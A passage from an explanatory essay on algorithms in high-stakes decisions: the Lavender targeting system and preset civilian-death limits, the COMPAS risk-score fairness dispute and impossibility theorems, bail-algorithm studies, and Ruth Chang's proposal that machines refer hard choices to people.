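In both accounts, Lavender helped officers identify probable militants and did not weigh anyone's life against anything. If the officers are right about the limits, people decided that up to 15 or 20 civilians could be killed for one junior militant, and the software let the army apply that limit to thousands of households. People also decided to attack the targets at home, which made it much more likely that civilians would be present. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, researchers who argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, gave an interview titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026),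 a reasonable description of a preset limit.

Such a limit doesn't account for differences in military value between targets of the same rank. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the limit is 15 civilian deaths for any junior militant. It would be the same for a man who guards a warehouse as for the only technician in the area who can repair rocket launchers.

| | The guard | The technician |
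|---|---|---|
| Other people in the home, all civilians, whom the strike would kill | 14 | 14 |
| Probability that the target really is a militant | 60% | 95% |
| Deaths on the army's own side that the strike would prevent, if so | 1 | 20 |
| Other opportunities | Walks to work every morning; a strike on the road would kill one bystander | None |

Both strikes are within the limit. If the supposed guard is not a militant, the strike on him kills one more civilian and prevents no deaths. On average, it kills 14 + 0.4 = 14.4 civilians and prevents 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 deaths, which is 24 civilians killed for each death prevented. The strike on the technician kills an average of 14.05 civilians and prevents 19 deaths, or about 0.74 civilians killed for each death prevented. Using the weight *w* from the rocket example at the start, a commander would need a *w* above 24 to justify the first strike by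 this calculation, while the second is justified even if the commander counts every death equally.

Because the limit sets only the number of civilians who may be killed per target, the value it implies for a civilian life varies more than thirtyfold between the two homes. The limit can also be too strict. If 16 people were at home with a technician whose death would save 60, an officer who applied the limit mechanically would have to hold fire.

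The limit also doesn't account for alternatives. The army could attack the guard on the road and kill one bystander instead of 14 people, so bombing the home would breach the duty to take precautions even if the limit were 100. According to the officers, the army sometimes had a more precise bomb but did not want to use it on a junior militant. Saving the bomb is also a judgement about the value of civilian lives, though it looks like a decision about supplies.

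An officer's estimate would be less certain than the 14 in the table. Critics said that the army sometimes estimated how many people were in a building from the share of the neighbourhood that had evacuated. If 40 people normally live in a building and 65 per cent of the neighbourhood has left, the estimate is 14. But the building may be empty, or all 40 may have stayed and taken in relatives. The IDF called this criticism partial and flawed, saying that it also used other methods, such as visual surveillance, when it could. It accepted that officers lacked the time or resources for certain checks in some phases of the war, but said that this did not violate the law, which only requires them to consider the information reasonably available. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

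A limit on civilian deaths per strike also doesn't limit the total. For a list of 37,000 people, an allowance of 15 to 20 civilian deaths each would have permitted the army to kill between 555,000 and 740,000 civilians. Nobody alleges that it killed that many, and the film puts the number of Palestinians killed in the war, civilians and fighters together, at more than 73,000.

In the commentary *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) accuses Israel of genocide and argues that when an army produces targets by the thousand, examining the strikes one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result. The IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. It rejects the accusation of genocide and notes that the laws of war put no cap on the number of lawful strikes.

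If every strike were proportionate, it would be hard to object to the number of strikes alone, except where killing another warehouse guard brought less military advantage than killing the first. Speed matters more if the limit is wrong. A limit that is too high by one civilian could lead to 50 extra civilian deaths in a campaign of 50 strikes and 15,000 in a campaign of 15,000, and an army with slower targeting would have had more time to notice the error.

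### Would people judge better?

A careful officer would presumably see that the strikes on the guard and the technician are different, but two careful officers might disagree about how many civilian deaths either strike could justify.

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this with 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The researchers examined whether participants agreed with one another, responded to the factors that ought to matter, and resisted bias.

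Unlike the members of the public, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing with one another on a number. Ignorance of the rule can't explain this disagreement, because they had studied or applied it for years and knew whether each factor should raise or lower the number.

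Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. But they were answering a questionnaire several years before the war in Gaza, so the result is weak evidence of how many civilian casualties Israeli officers accepted after 7 October.

Training may at least reduce bias. Van Aaken's *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* describes experiments in which the wording of a case had little effect on judges who applied the proportionality test used in constitutional law. That test differs from the one used in war, though, and judges who aren't swayed by wording may still consistently disagree with each other.

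### Two ways to read the disagreement

One reading is that there is no agreed number to program. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing number as a coefficient that would be multiplied by a target's military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," Sulitzeanu-Kenan says, and the researchers had hoped the experts would supply it. An engineer could take the median of the experts' answers, but a panel of American officers would give a different median from a panel of Israeli ones, so choosing the panel would amount to choosing the number.

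The disagreement can also be read as a weakness of human judgement. If experts disagree this much, whether the people in a building live or die depends partly on which officer is on duty. Suppose half of an army's officers would accept up to 5 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and the other half would accept up to 25. A family of ten living with such a militant would have a 50 per cent chance of being bombed. A fixed limit of 15 would at least treat every such family the same way.

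This argument for consistency has considerable merit. As with Arkin's table, officers and lawyers can debate the limit calmly beforehand, and if they publish it, the commanders who signed it have to defend it. The limit also doesn't rise because an officer is grieving. One of Abraham's sources said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier. That remark supports both sides, since the same coldness may also have removed a reason to hesitate.

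But consistency by itself doesn't save lives. Previously, the family of ten and a family of 20 each had an even chance of being bombed. Under the limit of 15, the army will always bomb the family of ten and never the family of 20. Whether more or fewer people die depends on where the army sets the limit and how many families of each size it finds. According to the newspaper, military leaders set the figure of 20 for Gaza on the day of the attack, so the army didn't get the main benefit of deciding in advance, which is deciding calmly.

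The army also kept its limits secret, and armies have a serious reason to do so. An enemy who knows that the limit is 15 can protect a militant by keeping 16 civilians nearby, and Israel accuses Hamas of deliberately operating among civilians. Publishing the limits could therefore endanger the civilians it was meant to protect. An army could instead disclose its limits to a court or a parliamentary committee, or publish them after the war. That would allow some accountability without helping the enemy much, although the affected families still wouldn't know the rule while it applied to them.

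A fixed limit per target also ignores the relevant differences between cases, which the experts responded to well even though they disagreed about the scale. A formula could set one scale for every officer and still take those differences into account. For example, an army could allow at most two civilian deaths for each death it expected to prevent, which would rule out bombing the guard's home and permit the strike on the technician.

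The table's figures for how many deaths each strike would prevent are invented. A real officer could only guess at them, and an officer who wanted to approve a strike could guess high. Much of the disagreement would then shift from the value of a civilian life to the value of a target, where it might be harder to see.

A more modest proposal is to use the limit only as a ceiling, which commanders could never exceed, and still require them to judge every strike below it. This would prevent the most extreme decisions and leave some room to consider the circumstances of each strike. It would also be stricter than the system the Israeli military describes, in which a strike that exceeds a threshold is referred to a higher commander. Below the ceiling, though, whether the family of ten survived would again depend on which commander was on duty.

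Two responses to the experiment give up on finding an acceptable number of civilian deaths. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article on the study's philosophical implications, suggests using virtue ethics to consider what a commander of good character would do. That helps to describe a conscientious officer, but two officers of good character could still disagree about the technician. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would instead look at what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates civilian deaths afterwards. Under this approach, a reviewer of the strike on the guard would ask whether anyone had checked the intelligence, considered the road or counted the people in the building. Those questions have factual answers, and an officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man would fail such a review whatever number of deaths was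 acceptable.

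## The COMPAS risk score: fairness goals that cannot all be met

Judges in the United States decide whether people who have just been arrested should await trial at home or in jail, and many see a computer-generated risk score before deciding. Researchers can check such a score against the facts, unlike a judgement of proportionality, because they can see whether a released defendant is arrested again. Journalists did this in 2016 for a widely used score called COMPAS. In the argument that followed, the two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what would make the score fair, so more data did not end the dispute.

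### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica. The software gave each person scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, violence and missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe designed the reoffending score to predict whether someone would commit a new offence within two years. Researchers count arrests instead, since they can't observe crimes that the police never discover.

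According to *Psychological AI*, courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, and the company keeps the formula, which has more than 130 variables, secret. The formula is probably less sophisticated than this suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a weighted sum. Such scores do not use race as an input, but they do use age and criminal record, which can both be correlated with race.

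Broward County used the score mainly for decisions about release before trial, and other courts use risk scores in sentencing and parole. COMPAS is a decision-support system because the judge still makes the decision. A forecast of risk doesn't establish how much risk justifies jail. Some jurisdictions add a recommendation to the score, which a Minneapolis Fed article on bail in Kentucky calls a "normative mapping from prediction to action", and whoever writes that mapping sets the threshold.

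### Two ways to count the same mistakes

ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. It treated medium and high scores as predictions that a person would reoffend. These are its results for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
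| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). These are the false-positive rates. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, but only 28 per cent of Black defendants. It therefore tended to overestimate the risk from Black defendants and underestimate the risk from white defendants.

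Northpointe answered that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Of the 2,174 Black defendants labelled higher risk, 63 per cent reoffended, as did 59 per cent of the 854 white defendants with that label. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) compared reoffending at each of the ten scores and found that Northpointe was approximately right.

Both calculations use the same 805 Black defendants, who were labelled higher risk but did not reoffend. ProPublica calculated their share of all Black defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's defence depends on their share of all Black defendants labelled higher risk. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's figure, which gives the chance that the software will wrongly label people like them higher risk. A judge looking at a score of 7 needs to know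 what risk it indicates, and would be misled if that risk differed between Black and white defendants.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made an error in selecting cases by date, which raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also affected the figures for how often a label proved correct, but it had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

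### Why the rates come apart

Chouldechova showed that a gap like this is unavoidable under certain conditions. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and detection is the share of reoffenders whom the software labels high risk. Then:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection

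The formula is based on counting people. Multiplying the base rate by the detection rate gives the share of people who reoffend and are flagged by the software. Precision then determines the share who are flagged wrongly, and dividing that by the share who did not reoffend gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

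Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 50 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second reoffend. Suppose also that, in each group, 60 per cent of the people flagged as high risk reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people who reoffend were flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% detection) | 300 | 120 |
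| Total flagged (60% precision) | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the software flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If a flag means jail, they are also four times as likely to be jailed.

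If an engineer lowered group A's false-positive rate to 10 per cent, only 50 people in the group would be wrongly flagged. To keep precision at 60 per cent, the software could then flag only 75 reoffenders. It would miss the other 425, and detection would fall from 60 to 15 per cent. Raising group B's rate to 40 per cent at the same precision is impossible because 320 wrong flags would require 480 correct ones, and the group has only 200 reoffenders.

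The engineer could also give up equal precision. Suppose detection is 60 per cent and the false-positive rate is 10 per cent in both groups. Then 300 of the 350 flags in group A (86 per cent) are correct, compared with 60 per cent in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a flagged person from group A more harshly than one from group B, which is the kind of treatment a fair score should prevent.

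In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score with roughly equal precision for both groups was bound to have some gap in error rates. The actual gap may still have been larger than necessary.

### A theorem about every risk score

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, which needs no cut-off between high and low risk. They considered scores expressed as probabilities and three conditions:

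- **Calibration:** in each group, of the people who receive a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance among people who do not reoffend:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance among people who do reoffend:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Let *p* be the group's base rate, *x* the average score of those who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who don't. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*). The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, that is possible only when *x* is 1 and *y* is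 0, so every reoffender has a score of 100 per cent and everyone else has zero.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same number, but that score is useless for telling people apart. Even if the conditions need to hold only approximately, at least one will fail by a noticeable margin unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

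The theorem applies to risk scores produced by any method. A judge who estimated each defendant's risk from experience would face the same conflict, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer judges to machines. It also doesn't justify a bad score, since scores can also be unfair in avoidable ways.

These fairness goals cannot all be met at once outside the two exceptions, but the mathematics does not determine which goal to give up. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

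### Which goal should give way?

Northpointe's defenders can argue that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair. A heart test that is equally precise for the old and the young will produce more false alarms among healthy old people than among healthy young ones, and few people think this wrongs the old. But a false alarm on a heart test leads to another appointment, while a defendant wrongly rated high-risk may lose a job after a few weeks in jail. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high score may be a benefit. If a county responded to a high score with supervision or a lift to court, the equation would still hold, but a false positive would do much less harm.

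The base rates measure arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing. A calibrated score would then predict arrests correctly but overstate how dangerous Black defendants are relative to white defendants. Better records could narrow the disagreement about the true rates of reoffending, and if those rates turned out to be equal, one of the theorem's exceptions would apply. If they still differed, officials would have to weigh protecting people who would not reoffend against having a score that means the same for everyone. Some philosophers doubt that such goods share a common scale, and Ruth Chang's proposal is designed for that possibility.

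A legislature could make that choice openly and have software apply it. COMPAS doesn't offer that openness, because its formula is secret.

### The case for letting the algorithm decide

The best-known evidence for automation comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent at the same jailing rate as the judges, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime also fell in the simulation.

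Such a comparison is difficult because if a judge jails someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended. Assuming that jailed defendants would behave like released ones with similar records is risky, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the records, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers relied on the fact that cases were assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would jail, so the researchers could observe how such people behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about reoffending.

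The model did well partly because the judges did badly. They released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it kept their general policy without their day-to-day inconsistency. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe inconsistency as a general problem in criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge's decisions vary from day to day.

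In the simulations, the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because decisions that fall well short of what is possible can improve by several measures at once. For every 1,000 people whom judges now jail, a county could use the gain to jail as few as 581 with no more crime, to keep jailing 1,000 and have less crime, or to do something in between. The model can list these options, but someone still has to choose among them, because its predictions don't determine which one is best.

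COMPAS is a much weaker predictor than this model appears to be. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 people recruited online, most with no legal training, read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. They were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. But they had the unrealistic advantage of learning immediately after each answer whether it was correct. People did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

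### What happens in real courtrooms

The bail simulation is now old, and it tested a model deciding alone. In practice, judges see a score and often ignore it. New York City's assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 per cent of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation in about half of non-violent cases and less than a third of violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025).

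Judges may have good reasons to overrule a score, since they can see things it leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that in bail cases 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges took more notice of violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The study covered only 62 judges, too few to show much about what makes a good one, but its results suggest that a rule forbidding all overrides would also prevent valuable ones.

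Randomised trials have produced less favourable results for the algorithms. The first in a real court tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which scores defendants on age and criminal history. Judges who saw it followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time but made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it. Using the method set out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), researchers then estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such tools have so far had modest effects at most.

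In a Utah trial of 9,855 cases, analysed in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the same tool was more lenient than judges. When judges could not see the PSA's recommendation, they imposed cash bail against it in 52.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 46.1 per cent when they could. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to a new crime, the burden of cash bail and the regret of having detained someone unnecessarily. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Two officials could therefore accept every result of the trial and still disagree about whether to keep the PSA, like the two commanders who disagreed about *w*.

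Imai and colleagues also note that a risk score doesn't predict the effect of bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of being arrested again if released without cash bail. Bail would cut the first one's chance to 10 per cent and leave the second one's unchanged. Their risk scores would be the same, but the judge would have a reason to impose bail only on the first. The researchers propose "triage scores" that take account of outcomes both with and without cash bail. These would give judges more useful factual information, but officials would still have to decide how to weight the outcomes.

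### What the law requires

American and European law have mostly responded by requiring a person to stay involved. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man whom COMPAS had rated as high risk argued that using a secret formula at sentencing violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but said that the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings for judges, including one that studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. That warning gives judges no way to correct for the problem in a particular case.

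Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal courts. A judge who reads a score and then decides would not normally be making a solely automated decision. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person make the final decision does not always avoid the rule.

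The EU's AI Act goes further and already bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, watching for automation bias, and being able to override or stop the system. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. For systems used in law enforcement and the courts, it now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

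None of these rules specifies whether to prefer equal false-positive rates or scores that mean the same in every group, so that choice is left to whoever designs or reads the score. The rules also depend on the reader's review being useful, which the mistaken strike at Minab gives reason to doubt.

### What the public would choose

Lawmakers could ask the people who would live with their choice. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 Americans about decisions on prison sentences, mortgages, jobs and health insurance. Participants found human decisions more acceptable than automated ones in every case except insurance. Neither had majority support for prison sentences, where 46 per cent found human decisions acceptable and 33 per cent found automated ones acceptable. Participants from minority groups were less accepting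 of automated sentencing than the others, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

The survey also asked participants to trade accuracy against fairness. In the prison case, 80 per cent put accuracy first, including 45 per cent who accepted a strongly biased system. This does not show public support for Northpointe's side of the argument, because participants were not choosing between two kinds of fairness. The unbiased system on offer also gave "highly incorrect" results, which few people would want used in sentencing. The researchers described bias as "favoring brunettes", choosing mild wording so that people would answer honestly. Hair colour has no history in American courts comparable to that of race, so someone who tolerated a system that favoured brunettes might well reject one that favoured white defendants.

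## Ruth Chang's proposal: machines that hand hard choices to people

Officials who have to trade one kind of fairness against another have no agreed way to weigh the two. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, thinks many choices are like this, and wants engineers to build machines that recognise such choices and pass them to a person.

Chang's proposal lets machines make decisions and reserves only one class of them for people. Some technologists want a strict rule that software may advise people but never decide for them. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls this unfortunate because no government could enforce such a rule worldwide and it comes too late. Algorithms already choose what news people read and who qualifies for a mortgage. Chang would rather make these machines safe and useful.

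### Fifty deaths or an occupied town

Suppose a commander can either defend a town of 20,000 people or withdraw from it. If the commander defends it, 50 people will die and the town will stay free. If the commander withdraws, no one will die, but the residents will live under occupation, without their own courts or elections. The commander knows all this and, after long thought, judges that neither option is better.

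It is tempting to conclude that the options are equally good. The small-improvement argument, which Chang sets out in *Hard Choices* (2017), is a way of testing that. Suppose that engineers find a safer place for a trench, so that defending the town will cost 49 lives instead of 50. If the original options had been exactly equal, saving one life would tip the balance and the commander should now defend. But a commander who was torn at 50 deaths will probably still be torn at 49, and that doesn't seem irrational. In steps:

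1. Defending at a cost of 50 lives is neither better nor worse than withdrawing.
2. Defending at a cost of 49 lives is better than defending at a cost of 50.
3. Defending at a cost of 49 lives is not better than withdrawing.
4. Therefore defending at a cost of 50 lives and withdrawing are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

No program that gives each option a single score can represent these judgements. By step 1, defending at 50 deaths and withdrawing must have the same score, since neither can be higher. By step 2, defending at 49 deaths must score higher than defending at 50, and therefore higher than withdrawing, which contradicts step 3. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help, because either two scores are equal or one is higher. Someone who wants to keep the single score has to reject step 3 and say that one life settles the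 matter.

### Why the choice is hard

Chang uses a medical case to argue that the commander's difficulty need not come from a lack of knowledge. A patient has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, and all that matters is which is less painful to the patient. A doctor knows no further fact that would settle the choice. Yet the patient may reasonably find neither option less painful, and also deny that they are equally painful. Some philosophers hold that such cases always have a right answer that nobody knows, but this is a minority view.

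Incommensurability isn't enough either. Chang calls options incommensurable when no common unit measures them. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but it's easy to say which contributes more to a person's well-being. (Other philosophers use "incommensurable" more broadly, for any pair of options that behaves like the commander's.) The commander's options don't seem incomparable either. If defending the town led to one death, most people would say it was better than withdrawing, and if it led to 15,000 deaths, they would say it was worse.

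Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par if there is a real difference in value between them that favours neither. They are very different in kind but fall in the same overall range of value, like two essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but dull. Two options that are each on a par with a third need not be on a par with each other. For example, defending with 49 deaths and defending with 50 deaths are both on a par with withdrawing, but defending with 49 deaths is better than defending with 50.

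In Chang's view, when two options are on a par, nothing about the options themselves could justify flipping a coin, though an outside consideration, such as a lack of time, might. A person can instead settle the choice by committing to something that one option offers. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to a life of intellectual excitement, and the commitment creates a new reason to become a philosopher. A commitment can create reasons only when the existing reasons are on a par, so nobody can acquire a good reason to murder by committing to it.

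People can also drift, which means choosing an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please their parents. Chang considers drifting rational too.

### What the machine would do

Chang argues that current AI systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, so they force an answer where people would find the choice hard. A redesigned machine would decide the easy cases itself, but stop at hard ones and wait for a person.

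That person must actually make the commitment. A machine may be able to predict what someone would commit to, but Chang holds that if the person doesn't commit, the machine's values diverge from the person's, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. On this theory, the commitment itself makes one option better, so a machine that acts on a predicted commitment acts on a reason that doesn't yet exist.

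If two options are on a par, though, neither is worse, so it's not obvious what harm a machine does by picking one. When an interviewer raised a similar objection in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be good, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, makes the same point by describing people who face hard choices as authors rather than detectives, and extends it to companies and societies.

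This is a good reason not to let software choose your career. It is less clear how it applies to the commander, whose decision will mostly shape other people's lives.

### Can software represent parity?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's theory to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not make. Engineers train a machine-learning system to raise or lower a single number, the value of its objective function. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising a total reward. That assumption is false if some options are on a par.

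Goodman thinks this also undermines a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to work out what people value by watching what they choose. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the machine infers that she finds the pie at least as good. But she may have found them on a par and committed to one, in which case there was no prior preference to discover. Goodman also regards competing definitions of fairness as on a par, so people have to commit to one before engineers can build it in. Delegating such a choice to AI, Goodman writes, is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

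Goodman is right that a single score per option can't represent parity, but that doesn't mean AI can't. The number used in training doesn't have to be a score for the options. Engineers could train a system to sort choices into "first option", "second option", "equal" and "hard", and use the objective function to measure how often it sorts them correctly.

Reliable examples to train it on are hard to find. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls telling hard choices from other kinds the identification problem. Records of what people chose don't show which choices were hard. Someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it at random, or found the choice hard and then formed a preference by deliberating. Researchers could ask people directly, but most people would struggle to distinguish a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty. A panel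 of trained philosophers might manage it but would hardly represent the public.

Engineers who want to avoid a single score often use Pareto optimisation, which discards an option if another is at least as good on every goal and better on one. This would rule out defending the town with 50 deaths when the commander could do it with 49. But if defending the town meant one death, it would keep both defending and withdrawing, because each is better on one goal, even though most people would find that choice easy. Wang points out that, by the same logic, Pareto optimisation can't rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake.

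Wang's own suggestion is to give the machine several scoring models, each with slightly different but defensible weights, and let it act only when they all agree. For example, three models might accept up to 30, 55 and 80 deaths to keep the town free:

| Cost of defending | Model that accepts 30 | Model that accepts 55 | Model that accepts 80 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | Defend | Defend | Defend | Defend |
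| 49 deaths | Withdraw | Defend | Defend | Hard choice |
| 50 deaths | Withdraw | Defend | Defend | Hard choice |
| 100 deaths | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |

All three models rank 49 deaths as better than 50, but that improvement doesn't settle whether to defend or withdraw. The machine therefore reproduces every step of the small-improvement argument. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren worried that parity would be very hard to compute because engineers would need enormous datasets describing how pairs of options relate, but this machine needs only three ordinary scores.

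Wang has not tested whether this would work in a real system, and it would probably be slower and more expensive than using one model. Someone would also have to make a moral judgement in advance, by deciding that 30 and 80 are the limits of what is defensible. If an army narrowed the range to 50 to 52, its machine would hardly ever refer a decision to a person, but the army could still claim that it hands every hard choice to one.

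Language models can already label a choice as hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model is predicting text and has no stake in the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona. But Chang's proposal only requires the machine to stop at the right moments and hand the choice to a person. If a language model did that reliably, the commander would have little reason to care whether it had really found the choice hard.

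### Can a machine commit?

Even a machine that identified every hard choice would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. To resolve a hard choice in Wang's sense, an agent has to form a preference by deliberating, not just pick an option. People do this by reconsidering what they want. Some AI systems can modify their goals a little, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

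Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. People have normative powers, which let them create reasons or duties by an act of will, as when they make a promise or sign a contract. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect, so its choice doesn't create a reason for anyone.

That seems right about most existing machines, but it doesn't rule out a machine that could commit. Wang leaves the possibility open and asks whether anyone should want such a machine. If it could settle hard choices as people do, it could also revise its own goals, perhaps in ways its designers would regret.

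Machines' inability to commit may also not matter. Laitinen and Sahlgren wonder whether a robot could treat both options as good enough, flip a coin and carry on. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not for every hard choice. If it were also fine for the decision about the town, the machine would not need to refer that decision to the commander.

### Is it only vagueness?

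In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), the philosopher John Broome argues that there is no fourth relation and that "better" is just vague in hard choices. It can be unclear whether a reddish orange is redder than a certain purple, because "redder" has no exact boundary in such cases. In the same way, "better" can be made precise in several ways. If the line is drawn at 30 deaths, withdrawing is better than a defence that results in 50, and if it is drawn at 80, defending is better.

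Broome's example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between caring for his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Something similar could happen to the commander. On Monday, 49 people would die if the commander defended the town, and the commander decides to withdraw. On Tuesday, before the troops have left, the enemy brings up more guns, so 55 people would now die in the defence. The commander then decides to defend the town after all. Six more people die than if the commander had defended it on Monday.

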